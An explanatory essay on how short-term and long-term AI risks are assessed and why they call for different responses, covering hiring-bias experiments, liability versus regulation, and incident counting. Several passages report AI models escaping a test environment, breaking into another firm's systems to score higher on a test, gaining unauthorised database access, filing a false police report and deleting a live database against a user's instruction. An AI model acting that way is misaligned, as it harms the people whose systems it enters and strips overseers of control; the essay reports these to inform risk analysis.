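# Short-Term and Long-Term Risks from AI: How They Are Assessed and Why They Call for Different Responses

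## What do "short-term" and "long-term" AI risk mean?

People who assess the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them into two groups. Short-term risks, which many authors call "near-term", are actual or possible harms from AI systems that are in use now or soon will be, such as unfair hiring decisions or false medical advice. Long-term risks are harms that assessors expect mainly from much more capable AI, or harms with very lasting effects. The standard example is an AI system that escapes human control, which at worst could lead to human extinction. The two labels are common and convenient, but they are a poor guide to when a harm will arrive, as two recent cases help to show.

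### A hiring tool and an escape

Many employers use software to screen job applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, treat applicants equally when used for this screening. They gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same schooling and work history and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. For each candidate, the model answered yes or no to whether the firm should arrange a phone interview.

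The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, answered yes to White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black-coded names. An earlier field experiment with real employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. The name made no difference in about 94 percent of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, the model answered yes only to the White-coded name 953 times and only to the Black-coded name 443 times. No rejected applicant could have detected this gap from a single refusal. Models from 2024 onward either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-coded names, by as much as 3.01 points.

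Gao and colleagues tested models in an experiment, not a firm's product, but the problem could affect many people in practice. More than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim against Workday, which sells hiring software, and the further classes that the plaintiffs propose could include millions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes the allegations, saying that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age claim.

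The other case dates from July 2026, when several OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment where the company was testing how well they could exploit weaknesses in software. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models took information that helped them score higher on the test, and that the immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Another escape in September led the company to pause training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

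These cases differ in the form of the harm and the evidence for it, not in timing, since people were dealing with both in 2026. A biased screening tool does harm through many ordinary decisions, each affecting one person, so assessors can detect and measure the harm with a large enough sample. The escape was a single event with modest damage. It matters chiefly for what it suggests about a more capable system or a more dangerous setting, and assessors have to extrapolate that risk from very few events. Booth observes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

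### Risk and the size of a harm

Assessors use "risk" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it often just means danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If a harm of size *c* has probability *p*, the expected harm is *p* × *c*, and if several outcomes are possible, the expected harm is the sum of these products.

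A single average can mislead, however. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example from hiring in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. Under a common legal yardstick, a selection procedure is unfair if any group's selection rate falls below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. Suppose two tools both have an expected ratio of 0.85, so both pass on average. The tool whose ratio varies more from one use to the next will fall below 0.8 more often. In the paper's illustration, this raises the probability of a harmful result by over 60 percent, though the average stays the same. If the expected ratio is 0.75, more variation instead makes an acceptable result more likely. Wilson and colleagues therefore adopt a definition from risk science in which risk is uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, together with their severity, for something that humans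 value.

They also distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Stochastic uncertainty is variation among similar cases that more knowledge cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which further study can reduce. The uncertainty about the 80 percent line is epistemic, since no evidence shows that it marks unfairness better than 70 or 90 percent would. The uncertainty about loss of control is also largely epistemic. Bengio and colleagues say experts disagree about it because they have different views of what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

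A *malfunction* is a failure in which an AI system behaves in a harmful way that nobody intended. Three other terms describe the size of a possible harm rather than its cause. A *societal-scale risk* is possible harm to a whole society or its institutions, whether or not it threatens human survival. A *catastrophic risk* is possible harm on a very large scale, but authors and legislators set different thresholds for it. Booth describes laws in California and New York that require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. An *existential risk* is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The death of everyone alive would be about eight orders of magnitude larger than fifty deaths, so "catastrophic" is not very informative unless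 an author states the threshold.

### Sorting by cause

Bengio and colleagues do not sort risks by date at all. Their three categories depend on how the harm comes about.

The first category is malicious use, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm: fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, or help with biological and chemical weapons. The second is malfunctions, which cause harm that nobody intends. The third is the effects of wide deployment on the economy and society, such as lost jobs and people becoming less able to think and choose for themselves. Bengio and colleagues call this third category "systemic risks". The European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, so it is safer to reserve the term for the Act.

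The category of malfunctions groups harms of very different severity because in each case a system departs from what its makers or users intended. It includes what Bengio and colleagues call reliability challenges. For example, language models have invented legal precedents that then appeared in lawyers' briefs, and in one study they gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. The category also includes loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about whether outcomes such as human extinction are plausible.

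That grouping is defensible because the system's power to act increases from one end to the other. A chatbot's error does harm only if somebody relies on it, whereas an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can do damage before anyone can step in. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: the system must be able to undermine oversight, it must tend to use that ability in harmful ways, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

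The July escape falls somewhere along this range. Some observers told Booth that it was the first real instance of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. It does not meet the stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control, but it was far more than a wrong answer. It also came only months after Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control as they define it.

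Biased hiring is harder to classify. It could count as a malfunction, or as an effect of wide deployment once thousands of employers rely on similar tools. The 2026 assessment does not settle this, because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, and note that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, consider these broader concerns. This division of labour is reasonable, but it tends to reproduce the old split between two kinds of risk under new names.

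### How the labels arose

The split is older than today's AI systems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on the possibility of radically transformative AI. Baum traced the futurists to the field's early days. In 1965 I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intellect. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow systems built for particular tasks, and many came to see talk of anything more ambitious as a threat to their reputations.

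Two developments in the 2010s turned this difference of taste into a public dispute. Deep learning, which uses layered networks to learn patterns from large amounts of data, began to yield useful products, making both present harms and distant prospects seem more real. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. The researcher Kate Crawford argued in *The New York Times* in 2016 that such fears distracted from the discrimination that algorithms were already helping to spread. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

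In Baum's view, many futurists start from an ethical concern for all future lives and come to AI because it might alter the whole course of civilisation, while presentists start from existing AI and ask how it affects people. Baum considered the dispute a poor use of effort and proposed distinguishing instead between those who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it to benefit society.

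Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise called the perceived disconnect a mistake. They argued that research directions and policies adopted now could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on present problems could use the forecasts of those focused on the long term. They contrasted "immediate or imminent challenges", such as privacy and algorithmic bias, with longer-term concerns "that are less certain", such as AI with broad superhuman capabilities. Their distinction therefore involves certainty and technical ability as well as timing.

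These appeals have not closed the gap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the literatures on AI ethics and AI safety and found terms for catastrophic risk only in the safety literature, while the current effects of AI on labour and the environment featured much more prominently in the ethics literature. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to any such division. They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which puts work on bias and privacy in the same field as work on loss of control.

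### Four dimensions

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared definitions in the literature and found that authors often define "near-term" and "long-term" by different properties. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already grappling with, and long-term issues by technology, as those that would arise only, or to a much greater extent, with far more advanced AI.

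Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions, all of which are matters of degree. *Capability* concerns whether a harm comes from current AI or from much more advanced systems. *Time of impact* (which they call "impacts") concerns whether society feels the effects soon or far in the future. *Certainty* concerns how well anyone understands the issue, and *extremity* concerns how large the effects could be. Capability and time of impact are two things "near" and "long" might literally mean. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons why researchers choose one kind of problem over another.

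Four familiar risks fall at quite different points on these dimensions. The placements are rough, and a well-informed reader could dispute several of them.

| Risk | Capability | Time of impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Current AI | Now | Measurable, though size and direction vary by model | Small per decision, across very many people |
| AI-aided cyberattack | Current AI; stronger AI can do more | Now | Attackers' use documented; future balance with defenders unclear | From one victim to critical infrastructure |
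| Slow erosion of privacy | Current AI | Begins now, may unfold over decades | Single breaches documented; lasting effects speculative | Slight per incident, possibly society-wide |
| Loss of control | More advanced AI for the severe forms | Disputed; limited escapes in 2026 | Experts disagree widely | Up to human extinction |

If each dimension had only two settings, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and the usual labels describe two of them. Biased hiring is closest to the standard picture of a short-term risk, but calling even this risk "well understood" overstates what is known. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and that three-quarters of the published results included no estimate of variability. Gao and colleagues found that the bias reversed between older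 and newer models, so an assessor who measured it in 2023 and assumed it would persist would have had the direction wrong for many later models.

AI-aided cyberattack is short-term on every count except the scale of possible harm. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are actively using general-purpose AI, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. But an attack on a power grid could do as much damage as people usually associate with long-term risk.

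The two readings of time give different answers for privacy. The technology is already here, but its most important effects may come much later, as people gradually change what they expect others to know about them. Prunkl and Whittlestone were especially concerned about such cases. They asked whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and warned that researchers who treat advanced capabilities and distant impacts as the same thing may neglect such questions. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* raises the similar possibility that algorithmic bias could combine with unemployment and the growing power of technology companies to lock in extreme inequality.

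Loss of control is still a long-term risk in three respects: its severe forms seem to require more capable AI, experts disagree about how likely it is, and the worst outcome would be human extinction. But it is now doubtful that the risk is far off. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models have already escaped from test and training environments, and some forecasts now place a risk of human extinction within the next decade.

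In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was too far off to count as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never based his case on such machines being imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides misunderstood each other, and that they really disagreed about how important and how tractable the problem was for people working at the time. Anyone who now expects superhuman AI within years can no longer dismiss the threat as too far off, but may still doubt that the danger is likely, or that present research can do much about it.

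## Why do the two kinds of risk call for different responses?

How to respond to a risk depends partly on whether the harm can be corrected afterwards, not just on when it will arrive. If screening software favours one group of job applicants, the vendor can correct it and the people it rejected can sue. Neither remedy would exist if an AI system permanently escaped human control. Lawyers and economists make roughly this distinction when they divide responses into "ex ante" measures, which aim to prevent harm before it occurs, such as testing a model before its release, and "ex post" measures, which follow harm, such as repair, compensation and lawsuits.

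A fairly good rule of thumb is to respond to short-term risks with correction and to long-term risks with prevention. The rule works because of certain properties that usually, but not always, go with a harm's timing.

### What makes a harm correctable

The more often a harm recurs, the more people can learn from it. Gao and colleagues could detect a small bias in hiring because they repeated one test thousands of times. A vendor that changed its model could rerun the test to see whether the change had worked. When a harm happens only once, investigators have a single case to study and no chance to test a remedy.

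A remedy can restore what a victim lost only if the harm is reversible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, describes a July 2025 case in which an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform responded by separating the databases programmers experiment on from live ones. A company can usually rebuild a deleted database, at some cost, but nobody can bring back a person who has died or make a secret private again once thousands of strangers have read it.

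How fast a harm spreads matters because correction takes time, from hours for a software update to years for a lawsuit. A harm that spreads faster than the remedy will reach many people first. Every copy of a model has the same flaw, which makes the problem worse, but a company that runs the model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for all users at once. If the developer has instead published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

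A lawsuit also needs an identifiable victim and cause, and even very common harms may lack one or the other. Victims of biased hiring often cannot be identified, because a single rejection does not reveal bias. Research by the Bank of Korea, cited by the World Internet Conference, found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The researchers could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring. A young Korean without a job therefore cannot show a court which company's product, if any, was to blame.

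Finally, somebody must be able to pay the damages. A judgment against a bankrupt firm is worth little to the victims, and the prospect of one gives the firm little reason to take care.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Society can usually deal with frequent, bounded harms through a loop in which a victim reports an incident, the maker fixes the product, and the victim receives compensation. The lawsuits that eight American states brought against OpenAI in October 2026 illustrate this loop and how slow it is.

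The lawsuits followed incidents in which, the states allege, ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints also cover lesser harms, such as poor tax advice. Many of the people affected are identifiable, and some have filed their own lawsuits. In *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges a near-fatal injury and seeks damages and an order requiring safeguards for other users.

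Reports reached public officials over the summer. By mid-June a coalition of state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). That month Florida became the first state to sue. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state courts. The eight states share counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical.

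They mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving people by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. A family that sues over a suicide must show that the chatbot's answers contributed to the death, which may be hard if the person was already ill. A deception claim is easier in this respect because consumer-protection law generally lets a state seek penalties for a misleading claim without proving that it caused each injury.

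The states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes in how ChatGPT operates and stronger protections for users, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The court orders would be meant to repair the product, and the damages to compensate victims. Civil penalties usually go to the state instead of the victims, so their main purpose is to deter carelessness.

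OpenAI began adding protections before any court required them. The company points to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and in August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all the allegations may concern events before that version appeared. The states respond that the current product may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended. No court has yet decided the dispute. Because people are still using the product, investigators can compare its behaviour before and after each change, and that evidence can eventually settle the matter.

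The states have already completed one such round with Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The agreement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. Dozens of states had begun suing Meta in October 2023, so the process took almost three years, and a child who was 14 at the start was nearly 17 by the end. The lawsuits produced a remedy, although a slow one for a harm that builds up over months of use.

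Some parts of the October complaints do not fit the loop. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating "rogue" agents that broke into other companies' systems, and Iowa brings a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. Some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Idaho's complaint lists lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" together as irreparable harm. A court can at least put a monetary value on deaths and cyberattacks after they happen, but no court would remain to do so after a civilizational collapse. Requiring proof of alignment before development is a preventive measure, even though the demand appears in a lawsuit about past conduct.

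### Where the loop breaks

If an AI system permanently escaped control and caused damage on the scale of a world war, every stage of the loop would fail for a different reason. Investigators would have no earlier cases of the same kind to compare with the incident. Reports would reach the developer too late to help. Repair would require access to the system, which people would have lost. Compensation would fall short even if the courts survived, because nobody has enough money to cover that much damage. If humans went extinct, there would also be no one to compensate.

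The last failure matters before any harm occurs as well as after, because lawsuits prevent harm through the threat of having to pay. The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to take care in advance. Under safety regulation, a public authority requires precautions whether or not anyone has been harmed. Shavell compared the two on four factors.

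Two of the four factors generally favour liability. Firms often know more than officials about how risky their activities are and what it would cost to make them safer, and liability lets them use that knowledge. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas inspectors have to check careful firms as well as careless ones. The other two factors favour regulation. A firm may escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly across many victims, appears only years later or is difficult to trace. Biased hiring is a present-day example. The firm may also be unable to pay for all the harm it could cause.

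A firm may be unable to pay for most of the harm it causes. If a firm with $50 billion in assets caused $10 trillion of harm, about a third of annual US economic output, everything it owned would cover only 0.5 percent, leaving $9.95 trillion of harm uncompensated. Meta's settlement, which was large for such cases, would have to be more than 500 times larger to pay for this disaster.

The effect on the firm's precautions is just as serious. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand. On average this prevents $10 billion of harm, so society should want the safeguard. But the firm cannot lose more than its $50 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $50 million on average. If it cares only about money, it is $950 million better off without the safeguard. Raising the harm to $20 trillion would double the benefit to society but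 leave the firm's benefit unchanged.

The example exaggerates how indifferent a firm would be. Executives and engineers may also fear for their reputations, or for their own lives and families, since a disaster of this kind would affect them too. But the example still shows why liability alone gives a weaker incentive as the possible harm grows beyond what the firm owns, and why that incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes.

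Legally requiring firms to buy insurance would help up to a point. An insurer with more assets than the firm could pay for more of the harm and would have its own reasons to insist on precautions. However, insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from the many policyholders who make no claim cover the claims of the few who do. A catastrophe that strikes everyone at once leaves too few such premiums to cover the claims, and beyond some level the insurer cannot pay either.

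Shavell concluded that society should often use liability and regulation together. A safety rule sets a minimum that even a firm with few assets must meet, and the possibility of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to deal with dangers the regulator has overlooked. This seems right for AI, since courts can handle the errors of a chatbot but not the worst failures of some models, and a single company may create both kinds of risk.

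### Acting before the evidence is in

Regulation has its own difficulty because officials must know what to require. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they cannot yet foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is expensive and slow. The car was one of his examples. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought that the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

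Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. A legislator who had tried to regulate chatbots in 2020 would probably not have thought of teenagers who rely on them for companionship. In 2026 that problem is familiar, but a great many people and businesses depend on the same products. Legislators who act early may therefore target the wrong danger, and those who wait may have to act when correction is hardest. Collingridge recommended favouring technologies and decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out to be mistaken. He thought this was more promising than trying to forecast social effects.

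Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had already given an economic argument for that sort of flexibility in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked whether to develop a natural area when the development could not be undone and better information about its costs and benefits might arrive later. They showed that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits makes irreversible development look better than it is, because it leaves out the value of being able to learn more and then choose differently. They called this missing value "quasi-option value", and it exists even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

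To apply the argument to the release of an AI model, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the model is safe and brings society a benefit of 10, and a 10 percent chance that it does permanent damage of 60. Releasing it now is worth, on average, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, which is better than never releasing it. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 8. The developer would then release the model only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average, more than twice as much as releasing it now.

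Whether the developer should wait depends on whether the damage can be reversed and whether testing helps the developer learn if the model is dangerous. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the damage to 5 instead of 60, immediate release would have an average value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and waiting would be a mistake. It would also be a mistake if the developer learned nothing from the year of testing, because the risk would be the same and the benefit smaller, for an average of 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 = 1.2.

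This is a stronger case for caution than saying that a catastrophe would be terrible, but it has limits. Delay can also do irreversible harm. If an AI system would have helped find a treatment for a fatal disease, patients whom the treatment might have saved will die in the meantime. While a developer waits, a less careful competitor may release a similar model first. And some flaws appear only when many people use a system, so a developer will learn more about them from a limited release that can still be reversed than from a long wait in the laboratory. Such a release is close to what Collingridge had in mind.

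### Choosing among responses

Risk managers in companies have four standard responses to a risk: tolerate it, treat it, transfer it, or terminate the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, apply this list to AI. Treating a risk means making changes that reduce it, as OpenAI did with its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Transferring a risk means shifting it to someone else, for example through insurance. Termination can be temporary, and their example is the moratorium on AI development that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for in 2023. A company could also acknowledge some risk of human extinction from AI and tolerate it for now.

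Sætra and Danaher remark that transferring risk is a pleasant option for companies but not for society, which has no one outside it to take on a catastrophe. Society can still pool the risk of many small losses through insurance, make those who cause harm liable for it, or have the government ban or require certain conduct. Someone who tolerates a small, recurring harm can change course when the damage mounts up. That is not possible after an irreversible harm, so anyone who tolerates the risk of one needs to check regularly that it is still possible to intervene.

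Sætra and Danaher also argue that an organisation can deal with very different risks at the same time, as long as it considers them together and gives each a proportionate effort. They give the analogy of a chemical company that must prevent spills this year and also prepare for the end of its carbon-intensive business. No competent manager would drop either task because of the other. The four responses do not come with a rule for deciding which of them suits which risk.

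The World Internet Conference published one such rule in November 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2019 appeal to bridge near-term and long-term concerns, was one of the three people who led the work. The rule sorts situations by *urgency* and *potential consequences*, and gives each combination its own priority. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. In the table, only the superintelligence example comes from the conference's account of the rule, and the others are illustrations.

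| Situation | Priority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, with fairly local effects | Rapid response: report, contain, warn people and help them obtain remedies | A wave of scam calls using cloned voices |
| Less urgent, with wide effects that build up gradually | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment | Pupils who come to rely on AI for their schoolwork |
| Urgent, with wide effects that are hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment, and means to intervene afterwards | Advances that could lead to AI superintelligence |
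| Less urgent, with local effects that are easy to correct | Routine management and periodic review | Mistakes in automated summaries of meetings |

Safeguards before deployment include capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and red teaming, in which people look for weaknesses in the model and ways to misuse it. Developers would also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they must add safeguards or stop. After deployment, humans would still be able to take over, reduce the system's functions, restore an earlier version or shut it down. These are ways to preserve the options that Arrow and Fisher valued.

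The scheme does not use dates directly, which is its main advantage over the labels "short-term" and "long-term". The same kind of harm may belong in different rows in different settings, and it may change rows as AI becomes more capable or safeguards improve. The schoolwork example shows how monitoring can lead to an adjustment. In an experiment that the World Internet Conference cites, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with an AI tutor that could give answers directly. Those students did better in practice, but after losing access to the tutor they scored about 17 percent lower in examinations than students who had never used one. Schools that learn this early can change the tool or restrict its use.

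The scheme is less helpful in borderline cases. It has no numerical thresholds, so two officials could agree on every fact and still put a risk in different rows. It also leaves out two properties that mattered in the suits against OpenAI: whether anyone can identify a cause and a victim, and whether anyone can pay. It is therefore a guide to when people should act, but it doesn't settle whether liability could give developers enough reason to act or whether regulators must compel them.

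Slow harms that become irreversible are the hardest to classify. The two scales seem to call for long-term monitoring of these harms, because people have plenty of time to intervene, but Collingridge pointed out that a society may not notice when that time has run out. The document's opening summary has a broader rule, which recommends capability evaluations before deployment wherever consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, even if the situation is not urgent. This rule is better because the value of testing before an irreversible step does not depend on how quickly the damage would follow.

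### Present harms that need prevention, and dangers that give warning

If reversibility matters more than timing, there should be some present harms for which later correction is not enough. Death is the clearest example. The suicides that the states attribute to ChatGPT are short-term harms by any definition, and no damages can restore what the families lost. Society can still learn from these deaths, because there are several cases to compare and the product can still be changed. So a society may be able to correct a harm that is irreversible for each victim. If people rely on correction alone in such cases, others learn only after the first victims have suffered harm that cannot be undone.

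Medicine went through this with thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed to pregnant women from the late 1950s. Thousands of children were born with severe malformations before the makers withdrew the drug in 1961. Correction stopped the harm, but few people thought this was good enough, and in 1962 the United States Congress tightened the requirements a drug must meet before sale. There is a similar case for testing how a chatbot responds to suicidal users before releasing it, particularly because one company may serve much of the market. The states put ChatGPT's share of the American market at nearly half.

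Irreversibility matters, but so do the number of people at risk, the cost of prevention and how well anyone can foresee the danger. Cars, ladders and swimming pools also kill people, and no society demands that their makers prevent every death whatever the expense. Human extinction is irreversible, as a single death is, but it would also end all further opportunity to learn.

Large dangers that first appear as small failures pose a different challenge. Correction afterwards would be useless against a catastrophe that happened only once and without warning, but the events of 2026 do not look like that. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five leading AI developers in November, lists incidents that followed the July escape. The groups allege that AI agents tried to hack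 a university's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote-count data. They cite news reports that companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds and then thousands of such events.

Each of these incidents was much smaller than the catastrophe the groups fear, and together they allow something like the loop to operate. In August, 15 states demanded that OpenAI account for the July hack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California sued on 16 November to force the company to change its practices (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The advocacy groups went further and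 asked a court to halt development of new models, without seeking damages (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). These plaintiffs are using a past event, and a legal process for correcting harm, to try to prevent future harm.

How much the warnings help depends on whether the small failures have the same causes as the large ones. According to the World Internet Conference, mistakes in setting up test environments let models reach outside systems in three incidents at Anthropic, another leading developer, whereas in the OpenAI case a model got around the controls. A developer can correct a faulty setup and expect the fix to last. Blocking the route that one model found gives less assurance about the next model, which may be better at finding routes. A series of well-handled small escapes could even make people too confident.

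Warnings also have to reach somebody who can act on them. According to the advocacy groups, OpenAI did not discover the July escape until days after it happened. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. A longer interval between the first small failures and the first system able to cause a catastrophe would let people learn more from those failures, provided that someone records them.

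Small incidents could also help make up for the limits of liability. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable disaster, courts should add punitive damages to reflect that risk. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. In the earlier example, a firm that ran a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $10 trillion disaster would owe $10 billion on top of the actual damage, a sum it could afford. However, a court would need a credible estimate of the probability of something that had never happened.

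## How do assessors estimate harms that have happened and harms that have not?

For AI harms that are already common, such as fraud with cloned voices, assessors can start with records of past cases, as an insurer does for house fires. Their records are much poorer than an insurer's, however. For a permanent loss of control they have no past cases to count, so they have to rely on tests of what AI models can do, calculations of how a harm might come about, and the opinions of experts.

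### Counting incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a widely used count called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It includes both incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have led to harm. The World Internet Conference gives the monitor's totals as about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. That averages about 225 a month in 2024, about 383 in 2025 and at least 575 in 2026.

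The OECD monitor's software collects media reports, classifies them and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The total goes up when AI does more harm, but also when journalists take more interest in AI or when the OECD changes how it collects reports. The increase therefore doesn't show that AI does more than twice as much harm as it did two years ago.

A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of times people used AI, and nobody has a good figure for that. The monthly number of records rose about two and a half times between 2024 and 2026. If use tripled over the same period, then even if every record were accurate, the harm per use would have fallen by about 15 percent while the total harm rose.

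Incident databases also count each event once, whether it affected one person or a million, and they omit harms that nobody notices, such as the hiring bias that Gao and colleagues measured. A controlled experiment can measure the rate of such a harm, which an incident database cannot do.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems raised at a workshop with 22 experts. Estimates of the damage from cyberattacks and similar events vary widely between sources, and the records rarely make clear what AI contributed. Common databases of software vulnerabilities, for example, do not usually record whether AI played a part. To work out how much AI adds to cybercrime, an assessor has to know how much there would be without it. That baseline is disappearing as attackers come to use AI routinely, so the problem will probably get worse. Jackson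 and colleagues think the only remaining method may be to recruit participants and compare what they can do with and without AI.

### What a clean record can exclude

The only record assessors have for a catastrophe that has never happened is the time that has passed without one. No AI system has caused a disaster that killed a million people in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This gives little reassurance, as a short calculation shows.

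Let *p* be the probability of such a catastrophe in any one year, and assume that it is constant and that the years are independent. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)⁴. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record excludes any value of *p* that makes this probability less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)⁴ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.53, so the record excludes only annual risks above about 53 percent. An annual risk of 20 percent would be appalling, but it would still produce four years without a catastrophe 41 percent of the time. Excluding an annual risk above 1 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

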